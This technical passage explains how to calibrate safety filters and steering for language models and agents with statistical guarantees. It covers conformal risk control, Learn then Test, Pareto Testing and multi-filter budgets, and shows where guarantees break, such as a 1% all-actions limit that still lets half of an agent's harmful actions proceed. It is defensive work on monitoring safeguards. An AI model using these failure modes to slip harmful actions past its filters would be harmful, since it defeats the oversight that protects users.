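Without the added "+ 1" in conformal risk control, even the average rate would exceed the limit, at 1.10%. The last column moves in jumps because k is a whole number. A developer who asks for δ = 5% gets 2.9%, since a fifth flagged prompt would raise it to 6.6%.

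Under conformal prediction, the true error rate varies across calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that it follows a Beta distribution when the scores have no ties. With 9 of 1,000 prompts flagged, the distribution is Beta(10, 991), which has a mean just under 1% and puts about 90% of error rates between 0.5% and 1.6%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes a developer's actual error rate as one draw from this distribution. Because that draw may exceed the limit about half the time, *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) recommends the high-probability rule when one type of error is much more serious than the other.

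The extra safety lets more harmful requests pass under the cut-off. With 4 flagged prompts, the average true rate is half of what the developer was willing to accept, and the cut-off is higher than it needed to be on most draws. More data brings the average true rate closer to the limit. With 10,000 benign prompts, conformal risk control allows 99 flags and the Neyman-Pearson rule allows 83, which corresponds to an average true rate of 0.84%.

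### Why a looser bound needs far more data

Some safety work uses a much blunter tool. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, build a detector that learns from safe text what a model's activations normally look like and flags whatever departs from that. For setting its cut-off, they prove a result based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. If the developer sets the cut-off so that at most a share q of n safe examples exceed it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false-intervention rate is at most

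q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the added margin is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed rate of 1% certifies only that the true rate is at most 5.3%. Even a cut-off that flags nothing can't certify a 1% limit with this many examples. Doing so would take 18,445 safe examples, about 62 times as many as the exact binomial rule needs. Chen and colleagues suggest this procedure as a possible one for deployment and didn't calibrate a threshold separately in their own experiments.

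The margin is so wide because the inequality covers every cut-off at once with the same margin. That margin has to be wide enough for a cut-off that flags half of all prompts, where sampling error on 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. For a cut-off that flags 1% of prompts, the standard deviation is only 0.3 points.

*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) shows that with a bound on the whole curve, a user can choose any threshold after seeing the calibration results and still quote a valid limit for it. This is useful for a developer who can't set α until they have seen how much harm each threshold catches. A developer who can set α beforehand doesn't need the wider margin that such a bound requires.

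### The smallest usable calibration set

Neither rule can certify the limit α if the calibration set is too small, even if the set contains no errors. Conformal risk control requires a set of size n with 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. The Neyman-Pearson rule requires that the chance of seeing no errors at a true error rate of α be at most δ, so (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Error limit α | Conformal risk control | Neyman-Pearson, δ = 10% | Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% |
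|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

(The discussion in Tong and colleagues prints the 29 and the 45 the wrong way round, as their own formula shows.)

These sample sizes are bare minimums. With a 1% limit, δ = 5% and only 299 benign prompts, the developer must set the cut-off at the highest benign score, so a single odd prompt can determine it. The developer needs 473 prompts before even one may score above the cut-off. Conformal risk control has a smaller minimum, but it doesn't guarantee that the particular threshold chosen meets the limit. If the cut-off is set so that none of 100 benign prompts is flagged, the true rate still exceeds 1% in 37% of samples.

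### Which examples count

In all these formulas, n counts only requests labelled harmful when the limit is on missed harm, and only requests labelled safe when the limit is on false interventions. Statisticians call such a limit class-conditional because it bounds the error rate within one class of examples.

Safe requests are usually easy to collect, but harmful ones may be scarce. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains about 10 harmful ones, too few to certify even a 5% limit on missed harm under the weaker guarantee. Collecting the 59 that the Neyman-Pearson rule needs would take about 5,900 random requests. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, 31 of whom have the rarer type. A 5% limit on misclassifying that type, with δ = 5%, would need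 59 held-out cases, almost twice as many as the data set contains. The paper avoids this minimum by assuming that the measurements follow normal distributions with a shared covariance. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which would be hard to defend for a language model's harm scores.

Some error limits use a different denominator. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a safeguard for an agent that operates a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is low enough. The loss is 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action, and conformal risk control limits the average loss over all proposed actions, both safe and harmful.

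Because the limit is a share of all proposals, including blocked ones, it allows more harm than it may appear to. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the safeguard blocks 500, including 10 of the harmful ones. The 10 harmful actions that go ahead are 1% of all proposals, so the safeguard meets a 1% limit even though it missed half of the harmful actions. The paper interprets a 1% limit as ensuring that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but 2% of the 500 actions the agent carried out were harmful. If fewer than 1% of proposals were harmful, the agent could carry out every harmful one and still meet the limit.

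A limit over all actions suits someone who wants to bound the total amount of harm in a known stream of work, but it is a weak measure of how well the safeguard recognises harm. The developer needs a class-conditional limit to measure that. Such a limit also stays valid when the share of harmful requests changes, as long as the harmful requests themselves remain similar.

### Deciding whether to steer at all

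In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) apply the same rule to a yes-or-no decision about steering a robot. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Rephrasing the instruction can turn a failure into a success, so the researchers trained a second model to supply new wording as the robot works. This method, which they call language steering, changes the text the robot receives but not the VLA's activations.

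Steering sometimes made the robot worse, especially in scenes unlike those used in training. The researchers therefore trained a predictor ψ that uses the first image and the instruction to estimate how much steering will change the success rate. In simulation, a policy of steering whenever ψ predicted no loss still steered in 38.9% of the episodes where steering did harm.

To limit this error, they raised the cut-off on ψ. They collected 20 calibration samples for each combination of changed scenery and changed wording, and kept only the cases in which steering had lowered the measured success rate. With m such cases, the cut-off is the prediction at rank

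⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the conformal rule for false interventions: with 99 harmful cases and α = 10%, the rank is 90 and nine cases lie above the cut-off, exactly as many as (k + 1)/100 ≤ 10% allows. If there are fewer than nine harmful cases, the rank exceeds m, the cut-off becomes infinite and the robot never steers. The cases in which steering helped play no part in setting the cut-off, though they determine how much useful steering it costs.

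| α = 10% | Harmful cases steered, before | Harmful cases steered, after | Helpful cases steered, before | Helpful cases steered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38.9% | 9.3% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Physical robot | 61.1% | 2.2% | 100% | 99.6% |

The simulation is good evidence that the rule works as intended. Jeong and colleagues also varied α from 5% to 40%, and the measured rate stayed close to the target over five random splits. The published rates imply that steering was harmful in about 43% of the simulated episodes, so the share of steered episodes in which it did harm fell from about 30% to just under 10%.

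The gain in task success was smaller. The robot succeeded in 70.9% of simulated episodes when it always steered, 75.0% with the uncalibrated predictor and 76.0% with the calibrated one. Even a slight measured drop in success counts as harm under the limit, so avoiding many harmful interventions may prevent few failures.

The physical robot results can't show how often the robot would steer harmfully in a new condition. The figures are consistent with a total of 360 episodes, 90 of them harmful, with the calibrated robot steering in two of those 90 (2.2%). The researchers ran 30 episodes per condition, so the 90 harmful episodes may come from only three conditions, and episodes that share a task and a scene are not independent. The researchers acknowledge that the proof covers new conditions only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

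A developer who steers a language model's activations can use the same design by fixing the steering coefficient and calibrating only the cut-off that decides which requests to steer. To limit how often steering spoils a good answer, the developer should compare replies with and without steering, and calibrate on requests where the steered reply was worse. At α = 10%, nine such requests are enough for the average guarantee, and 29 are enough for the high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%.

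## Choosing a setting when the error does not move in one direction

Missed harm and over-refusal can each fall and then rise again as a steering coefficient grows. Conformal risk control has no guarantee in that case, and it can fail even when every candidate coefficient meets the limit.

### How conformal risk control can fail

Suppose there are three harmful requests, A, B and C. Two, drawn at random, form the calibration set, and the third arrives during deployment. The developer accepts a missed-harm risk of one third. In the table, 1 means the steered model answers the request and 0 means it refuses.

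| Request | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Invented losses, for illustration only.*

With two calibration requests, the condition (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1/3 allows no misses, so the developer takes the smallest coefficient that misses neither request. If the calibration set is B and C, the developer takes λ = 1, and the model answers A. If it is A and C, the developer takes λ = 2, and the model answers B. If it is A and B, the developer takes λ = 3, and the model answers C. The safeguard misses the live request every time, although no coefficient misses more than one request in three. The same construction with twenty requests, twenty coefficients and a 5% limit also produces a risk of 100%. Angelopoulos (2026) writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the rule can "fail arbitrarily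 badly" on such losses.

The usual proof fails because a larger coefficient no longer always means a smaller loss. This should rarely happen in practice, because neighbouring coefficients tend to produce similar replies, but a developer who wants a guarantee still needs a method that doesn't depend on that tendency.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. The developer first fixes a grid of candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_N. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe:

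H_j: R(λ_j) > α

The developer deploys a setting only if the calibration data give strong enough evidence against its null hypothesis. The method does not depend on how the risk changes from one setting to the next.

A p-value measures the evidence. When every loss is 0 or 1 and the calibration examples are independent, the developer counts the errors k_j at setting λ_j and computes

p_j = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k_j)

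The p-value is the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true risk were exactly α. If the true risk is higher, a count this low is even less likely, so an unsafe setting gets a p-value of 5% or less in at most 5% of calibration sets.

Graded losses between 0 and 1 need a more general p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which takes the smaller of two valid bounds:

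p_j = min{ exp(−n·h(R̂_j, α)), e·P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂_j⌉) }

where R̂_j is the average calibration loss and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The formula applies when R̂_j is below α, since a setting with a higher average loss has no chance of passing.

Testing many settings makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Neyman-Pearson rule for a cut-off needed no correction for this, because every unsafe cut-off lay on the same side of a single boundary. Unsafe steering coefficients can lie anywhere on the grid, so the developer has to keep the chance that *any* of them passes at or below δ.

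The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of passing any unsafe setting to at most δ by requiring p_j ≤ δ/N for each of the N settings. Each unsafe setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so these probabilities add up to at most δ. The correction is usually too strict, because all the settings are tested on the same prompts and neighbouring settings tend to produce the same errors.

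Fixed-order testing uses the full δ for every test. The developer writes down an order for the settings, tests them one by one, and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

Either correction produces a set of certified settings, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them meet the limit. The developer may therefore choose any of them, even by looking at the same data again. For example, they can choose the certified coefficient at which the model refuses the fewest safe prompts. If the set is empty, the developer should not deploy any of the candidates based on these data.

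### Twenty coefficients and 500 prompts

Suppose the developer tests coefficients 1 to 20 on 500 harmful prompts, with α = 5% and δ = 5%. The numbers of missed prompts, invented for this example and listed in order of coefficient, are 140, 118, 97, 75, 58, 41, 29, 19, 14, 12, 9, 8, 7, 9, 10, 15, 18, 31, 52 and 80. Misses rise again after coefficient 13 because very strong steering starts to damage the text.

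A fixed-order test at the 5% level allows up to 16 misses, because a coefficient with 16 misses has a p-value of 3.4% and one with 17 has a p-value of 5.6%. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 5%/20 = 0.25%. It allows up to 11 misses, because 11 give a p-value of 0.11% and 12 give 0.26%.

| Correction | Level of each test | Most misses allowed | Coefficients certified | Chance of passing with a true risk of 3% |
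|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.25% | 11 | 11 to 15 | 18% |
| Fixed order, from 13 downwards | 5% | 16 | 9 to 13 | 67% |
| Fixed order, from 20 downwards | 5% | 16 | none | 67% |
| Four starts, at 20, 15, 10 and 5 | 1.25% | 14 | 9 to 15 | 46% |

*Calculated from the exact binomial p-value. In fixed-order testing, the last column applies only to a coefficient that the test reaches.*

Starting at 13 lets the developer deploy coefficient 9, while the weakest setting Bonferroni allows is 11. If over-refusal rises with the coefficient in this range, fewer safe users are refused at 9 than at 11. Starting at 20 certifies no setting, because coefficient 20 missed 80 prompts and the procedure stopped before reaching any of the good ones. The developer may have started there on the assumption that the strongest steering is the safest. The guarantee holds even for a bad order, but the developer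 has used 500 labelled prompts and learned only that coefficient 20 failed.

The order must not depend on the calibration data. A developer who tested the coefficients in order from fewest misses to most would certify every coefficient with at most 16 misses. That is the same as testing all twenty with no correction, so an unsafe coefficient could easily pass by luck. A legitimate order can come from theory, an earlier model, or a separate pilot set. Angelopoulos and colleagues split their data to learn an order when the settings have several dimensions.

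A developer who doesn't know where the best coefficients lie can start at several places. With four starts, each test uses δ/4, and from each start the developer moves down the order until a test fails. In the example, the test at 20 fails immediately, but testing from 15 continues down to 9. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme in which each setting begins with a share of δ, and when a setting passes, its share goes to its neighbours on a graph drawn in advance.

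The Bonferroni correction gets stricter only slowly as the grid grows. With 100 coefficients instead of 20, it would still allow 10 misses in 500 prompts. But it raises the minimum size of the calibration set. Even with no misses, a developer needs 117 harmful prompts to certify a 5% limit for one of 20 coefficients, compared with 59 for a single test at the full 5% level.

Fixed-order testing can also reduce the number of replies needed for steering. Moving a cut-off on a stored score requires no new replies, but each new steering coefficient requires a new reply to every prompt. Testing all twenty coefficients takes 10,000 replies, while the order that starts at 13 stops after six coefficients and 3,000 replies.

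With losses of 0 or 1, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value would allow only 14 misses in fixed-order testing and 10 under Bonferroni, so the exact binomial p-value is better whenever it applies.

### When the loss can be negative

An intervention can make some replies better and others worse, and a developer may want to limit the net damage. The loss is then negative where the intervention helps. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied such a loss in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. Their model reads user-supplied context, such as worked examples that may be wrong, and can answer from an intermediate layer once its confidence exceeds a threshold. Answering early can limit the effect of misleading context. The loss is the error with context minus the error without it, so it lies between −1 and 1.

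The measured risk was not monotonic in the threshold, so they used Learn then Test. Its p-values require losses between 0 and 1. An earlier method met this requirement by setting every negative loss to zero, which discards the evidence that context often helps. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale a loss between a and b, and its limit, in the same way:

loss' = (loss − a)/(b − a), α' = (α − a)/(b − a)

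The rescaled risk is within the rescaled limit exactly when the original risk is within the original limit. Across nine tasks, this method kept the risk within the limit and gave a speedup of more than 50% over earlier approaches.

Rescaling makes a tight limit harder to certify. With a = −1 and b = 1, a 5% limit becomes 52.5%, close to the middle of the range, where the bound allows for the most sampling error. With 500 examples and δ = 5%, a single Hoeffding-Bentkus test passes only if the observed average loss is about −5% or lower. The developer could therefore certify that the context does not hurt by more than five points only if it helped by about five points on average in the sample.

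### Average guarantees from stability

Learn then Test is conservative because its guarantee holds with high probability. Angelopoulos shows that a guarantee on the average loss can still hold when losses are not monotonic, if the selection rule is stable, meaning that leaving out one example barely changes the loss on that example.

The live request is, in effect, an example that the developer left out when choosing the setting. The loss on n + 1 exchangeable examples can be averaged with the setting for each example chosen from the other n, or with a single setting chosen from all n + 1. The stability parameter β is an upper bound on how much the first average exceeds the second, in expectation. If choosing from all n + 1 examples keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, then the expected loss on the live request is at most α. A developer who knows β can therefore run the rule with α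 − β as the limit.

For monotonic losses, Angelopoulos proves that conformal risk control has a stability parameter β of 0, which recovers the usual guarantee. In the three-request example, choosing λ from all three requests gives λ = 1 and an average loss of one third, while choosing it with each request left out in turn gives an average loss of 1. β is therefore two thirds, twice the limit, so no correction can make the rule meet the limit.

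β is hard to find. Angelopoulos proves a bound for any loss between 0 and 1 on a finite grid, if the examples are independent and the last setting never produces an error. With 500 prompts and 20 settings, the bound adds 9.6 percentage points to the limit, so a developer who aims for 5% can guarantee only 14.6%. Reducing the addition to one point would take about 59,000 prompts.

Smooth losses give a much smaller β. Suppose that no example's loss changes faster than L per unit of λ, that the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least m, and that much weaker settings do not come close to meeting the limit. Then β is at most L/(m(n + 1)). If individual losses can change ten times as fast as the average does at the crossing, this bound is about two percentage points with 500 examples.

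This bound does not apply to a plain count of refusals, because a loss of 0 or 1 jumps as the coefficient changes. A developer could instead use the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, estimated from many sampled replies to each prompt. That probability should change smoothly with the coefficient, though the developer would have to show how fast it changes.

Angelopoulos estimated β with the bootstrap, which resamples the calibration set with replacement and measures the gap on each new data set. For an image classifier that could abstain, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 examples. The classifier's accuracy on the images it classified was just below the 90% target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. For a smoother loss in tumour segmentation, the estimate was 0.00007, too small to matter. Learn then Test, run with δ = 10%, was more conservative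 in both cases.

These results suggest that instability is often small in practice, but the bootstrap estimate has no finite-sample proof. The estimate could also be too low, because a bootstrap data set contains many duplicates. Leaving out one copy of a request often leaves another in place, which may make the rule look more stable than it is.

### Searching from the safe end

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the selection rule as a step towards deciding how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. Conformal risk control takes the smallest setting λ that meets its inequality. The generalised rule takes the smallest λ such that it *and every larger setting* meet the inequality. The developer starts at the safest setting, moves towards weaker ones, and stops before the first violation. In the three-request example, this gives λ = 4 whenever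 C is in the calibration set and λ = 3 when C is the live request. The safeguard then misses one live request in three, which is exactly the limit.

The change is not enough on its own. Prinster and colleagues construct three graded losses on which the generalised rule fails. With a limit of two thirds, they are:

| Request | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
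| B | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any two calibration losses may now total at most 1. If the developer calibrates on B and C, every setting passes and the developer chooses λ = 1, where A has a loss of 1. Calibrating on A and C leads to λ = 2, where B has a loss of 1, and calibrating on A and B leads to λ = 3, where C has a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 1, which is 1.5 times the limit.

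A guarantee therefore needs smoothness and stability assumptions here too. If no loss changes faster than K per unit of λ, and replacing one calibration example moves the chosen setting by at most ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. If the developer knows K, they can remove the excess Kε by lowering the target. They calculate how far the chosen setting could move if each example's loss were replaced by the lowest or highest possible value, then lower the target until the sum of the target and K times the average movement is at most α.

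Prinster and colleagues point out that replacing an example is generally a milder test of stability than removing one, and that their rule is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's for a single setting. They tested the rule on an existing data set that breaks medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo into claims. They removed claims whose confidence fell below a threshold and defined the loss as the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits, the average loss stayed at or below the target, and the rule kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, often many more.

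The rule also requires a safest setting at which every example's loss is within the limit, and maximum steering may not meet that requirement. In the twenty-coefficient example, the developer would have to exclude the coefficients above 17 in advance and add a setting that refuses everything. The rule would then allow up to 24 misses and select coefficient 8, which had 19 misses. This coefficient is one step weaker than the weakest one Learn then Test permits, but the smoothness theorem does not cover the choice when losses are 0 or 1.

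A simpler method also gives an average guarantee with such losses. The developer can count a prompt as missed at λ if the model answers it at λ or at any stronger setting on the grid. These adjusted losses never increase as λ rises, so ordinary conformal risk control applies, and the true missed-harm risk cannot exceed the adjusted one. The drawback is that this method judges each prompt by its worst result at λ or any stronger setting. In the medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues found it more conservative than their own.

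Learn then Test is the best fit for a coefficient that will stay fixed after one calibration, because it handles counted errors without assuming smoothness. The stability-based rules make more sense for graded losses that change slowly with the setting, if an average guarantee is enough.

### Error rates among accepted answers

Even with an ordinary cut-off, an error rate can both rise and fall as the cut-off becomes stricter if the rate's denominator changes. Suppose a system delivers 100 answers, five of them wrong. A stricter cut-off that withholds 20 correct answers and no wrong ones raises the error rate among delivered answers from 5% to 6.25%. Users often care about this rate because they see only the delivered answers.

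In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers only when an uncertainty score is low enough. For an error limit α, they assign a loss of 1 − α to each wrong accepted answer, −α to each correct accepted answer, and 0 to each withheld answer. The error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when the average loss is zero or less. With α = 20%, four correct accepted answers offset one wrong one.

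An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, chose the loosest cut-off at which the calibration losses added up to −1 or less. Wang and colleagues show by exact calculation that this choice can exceed the error limit. In their example, the score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers are wrong when it is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% limit, the error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%, a small excess but enough to disprove the guarantee.

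Their analysis splits the average loss into two parts:

average loss on a new example = instability gap − safety reserve

The reserve is how far below zero the average loss lies when the rule uses all n + 1 examples. The gap is how much the average loss rises when the rule leaves out the new example. In the counterexample, the gap is 0.0248 and the reserve is 0.0227, so the average loss is 0.0248 − 0.0227 = 0.0021. Dividing this by the share of questions answered, 26%, gives the excess of 0.8 percentage points.

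The share of questions the system answers matters for any stability correction. Wang and colleagues point out that if the average loss exceeds its target by β, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed α by β/r, where r is the share accepted. A β of 0.006 allows an excess of about 0.6 percentage points when the system answers nearly everything, but six points when it answers one question in ten.

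Their correction starts from a strict cut-off, the anchor, whose average loss is known to be at most −η. The developer may then loosen the cut-off past at most h further calibration scores, and takes the loosest position in that window at which the calibration losses still add up to zero or less. A new example falls in the window with probability at most h/(n + 1), and at worst every answer there is wrong. The anchor's margin must cover that loss:

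(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η(1 − q)

where q bounds the chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe in the calibration data. In one experiment, η was 0.081 and n was 2,738, which allowed a window of 275 scores. A second version bounds the instability gap directly and demands a matching reserve, but it allowed only 190. The developer must certify η on separate data. The result is a hybrid guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the certification data, the error rate is within the limit on average over final calibration sets.

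Learn then Test can handle the same problem more simply. For each candidate cut-off, the developer counts the accepted answers, N_j, and the errors among them, K_j, and computes P(Binomial(N_j, α) ≤ K_j). The developer must choose the candidates using separate data.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 60 combinations of question set, model and limit. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the better version of their own method in 51 combinations, the same number in three, and fewer in six, by less than 0.3 percentage points. With a 20% limit on one set of common-sense questions, Learn then Test accepted 99.9% of answers with an error rate of 16.0%, while their method accepted 77.5% with an error rate of 7.8%. Much of that gap came from the choice of anchor, since a looser certified anchor raised their method's share to almost 100%. Learn then Test is still the better default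 for limiting errors among accepted answers, because it usually accepted more of them and its guarantee covers the cut-off the developer deploys.

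## Meeting several limits at once, and limits that no setting can meet

A company may want its chat assistant to miss at most 5% of harmful requests and also to refuse at most 5% of safe ones. Calibrating for only one limit leaves the other error unlimited, so the company has to calibrate for both.

### When one cut-off can meet both limits

For a cut-off on a fixed harm score, the limit on missed harm sets a minimum λ, and the limit on false interventions sets a maximum. A setting that meets both limits exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

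Sampling error narrows the range from both ends. A developer who accepts a total failure probability of δ = 5% can allow 2.5% for a mistake at each end. In the invented example with 200 harmful and 800 safe requests, the Neyman-Pearson rule then allows at most three missed harmful requests. The assistant missed four at λ = 0.7, so λ would have to be above 0.7, where the assistant refuses at least 120 safe requests (15%). With these data, no cut-off on this score can pass for both 5% limits, even though the observed rates at λ = 0.5 were 5% and 4%.

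More calibration data would bring the certified range closer to the true one, but it can't widen the true range. Rescaling the score doesn't help either if the requests stay in the same order, because the developer still has the same pairs of error rates to choose from. Bista and colleagues found that two standard ways of turning scores into realistic probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, made no practical difference to their coarse phishing scores. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), an ordinary classifier with an adjustable threshold did at least as well as the conformal methods when every face photo had to pass or fail.

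Only a score that separates safe requests from harmful ones better can widen the range. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves must be 3.3 standard deviations apart for both error rates to be 5%. A score with that separation ranks a random harmful request above a random safe one 99% of the time. If the limit on false interventions is 1% and the other limit stays at 5%, the score must rank the pair correctly about 99.8% of the time.

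Limits that push λ in the same direction don't conflict. A developer with separate limits on missed weapons requests and missed fraud requests can calibrate λ for each and deploy the larger value. For agents that call software tools, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate cut-off and limit for each type of field in a call. It pools field types that can't be certified alone into a high-risk group, where the limit covers only the average over the group.

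### Testing two limits on one candidate

A steering coefficient may have no single minimum or maximum, because its error curves can bend. The developer can instead test each candidate against both limits, as Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, explain. The null hypothesis is that the candidate breaks at least one limit, and its p-value is the larger of the two separate p-values:

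p = max(p for missed harm, p for false intervention)

A candidate that breaks the limit on missed harm can pass only if its p-value for missed harm is at most δ, which happens with probability at most δ. The same argument applies to false interventions, so the developer doesn't have to divide δ between the limits. At λ = 0.5 in the invented example, the p-values are 58% for missed harm and 11% for false intervention. The combined p-value is the larger of the two, 58%, so the candidate fails.

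The extra limit makes a good candidate less likely to pass. If the candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests use independently drawn sets of harmful and safe prompts, it has a 64% chance of passing both.

The number of candidates also grows quickly when a safeguard has several adjustable parts. Twenty steering coefficients and twenty cut-offs for deciding which requests to steer make 400 combinations. With 500 harmful prompts, a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the Bonferroni correction would allow only 8 misses, or 1.6%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes this correction for pairs of thresholds, but its main experiments use the uncorrected choice because it also kept errors under control on the datasets tested. That result does not guarantee the same control on other datasets.

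### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues avoid most of the correction by finding promising combinations on separate data. Their method, Pareto Testing, has four steps:

1. Split the calibration data into an optimisation set and a testing set.
2. On the optimisation set, measure the limited errors and anything else that matters, such as computing cost. Keep only the Pareto-optimal combinations, those for which no other combination is better on every measure.
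3. Sort these combinations by their combined p-values on the optimisation set, with the smallest first.
4. On the testing set, test them in that order at level δ and stop at the first failure. Deploy whichever certified combination does best on the remaining goals.

The order doesn't depend on the testing data, so fixed-order testing needs no further correction. If the developer uses 200 of the 500 harmful prompts for optimisation and 300 for testing, each test allows 8 misses in 300, or 2.7%. That is much easier to meet than 1.6%, despite the smaller sample.

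Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a small language model, using three thresholds that made it faster by skipping parts of its computation. They searched 6,480 combinations of thresholds to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. Across five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. On one task studied more closely, the methods that did not correct for multiple tests broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

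They also set two limits at once on a task called MNLI: one on the average loss of accuracy and one of 15% on the loss in the worst class. When the average limit was strict, it determined the setting, and the loss in the worst class stayed well below 15%. As they relaxed the average limit, the worst-class limit began to determine the setting, and relaxing the average limit further gained little. A developer with several limits should find out which one is determining the setting before renegotiating any of them.

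The method wastes effort on combinations nobody would deploy. It maps the whole set of trade-offs, although testing uses only a small part, as *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out. The monograph *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a later version that uses prior knowledge as well as data to arrange candidates in a graph from more to less reliable. When a candidate fails, the procedure skips everything below it in the graph.

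### Several filters, each with a budget

Many systems run several filters and act if any of them raises an alarm. The filters' individual error rates don't determine the combined error rates. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of the same kind of harm and block 5% of safe replies. Together they could miss 0% to 20% of that harm and block 5% to 10% of safe replies, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves bounds of this kind for tool-using agents.

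Adding a threshold can break an existing guarantee on the error rate among delivered answers. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) shows that this rate rises whenever the new threshold removes a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds together by putting the filters in a fixed order. Each filter has a score, a threshold and an action, such as refusing or adding a warning. The first filter in the order to catch a reply determines the action. If that is filter j, the reply incurs a loss V_j, and the average of this loss over all replies must stay within a limit β_j. Replies that pass every filter reach the user unchanged and have their own loss, which the method tries to minimise.

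Lowering a filter's cut-off makes it act more often, which uses more of its budget and lets fewer replies pass unchanged. The basic version of MultiRisk therefore takes the filters in order and lowers each cut-off as far as that filter's budget allows, given the cut-offs already chosen.

To obtain a guarantee, Joshi and colleagues add the highest possible cost, V_max, for the unseen next reply, as in conformal risk control:

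(total cost on n calibration replies + V_max)/(n + 1) ≤ β

Suppose each refusal counts as a loss of 1, a violence filter has a limit of 10%, and a privacy filter that runs after it has a limit of 5%. With 99 calibration replies, the violence filter can refuse 9. The privacy filter can then refuse 4 of the remaining 90.

When losses vary between replies, the privacy filter needs a further correction because its loss depends on the violence cut-off, which the developer chose using the same data. A slightly higher violence cut-off would let more replies reach the privacy filter. Joshi and colleagues therefore recompute the violence cut-off with its budget reduced by (V_max − V_min)/(n + 1), where V_min is the lowest possible loss. The recomputed cut-off is at least as high as the original. They choose the privacy cut-off as if the recomputed one were in use, but the deployed system keeps the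 original violence cut-off.

The correction works because a third cut-off lies between the original and the recomputed one. Someone who also knew the next reply's loss and score could calculate this third cut-off, and it would not depend on the order of the examples. The exchangeability argument therefore applies to it, and the extra caution extends the result to the deployed system. Repeating the correction in longer chains keeps each filter's loss within its limit on average over calibration sets.

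### The experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF

Joshi and colleagues tested three filters on replies by Alpaca-7B, an open model, to questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection with safety labels. Two filters used scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. One score covered violence, weapons and self-harm, and the other covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third filter used perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was about its own words. Each filter replaced the replies it flagged with a short refusal, and the study penalized each refusal by how unhelpful a reward model rated it.

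The researchers used 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Each limit started at 10% of the maximum loss. They then raised one limit at a time to 50%, using 101 values including both endpoints, while the other two stayed at 10%. Measured losses stayed close to the limits over a wide range. The corrected and basic versions gave almost the same results because adding one maximum loss to 500 examples changes little.

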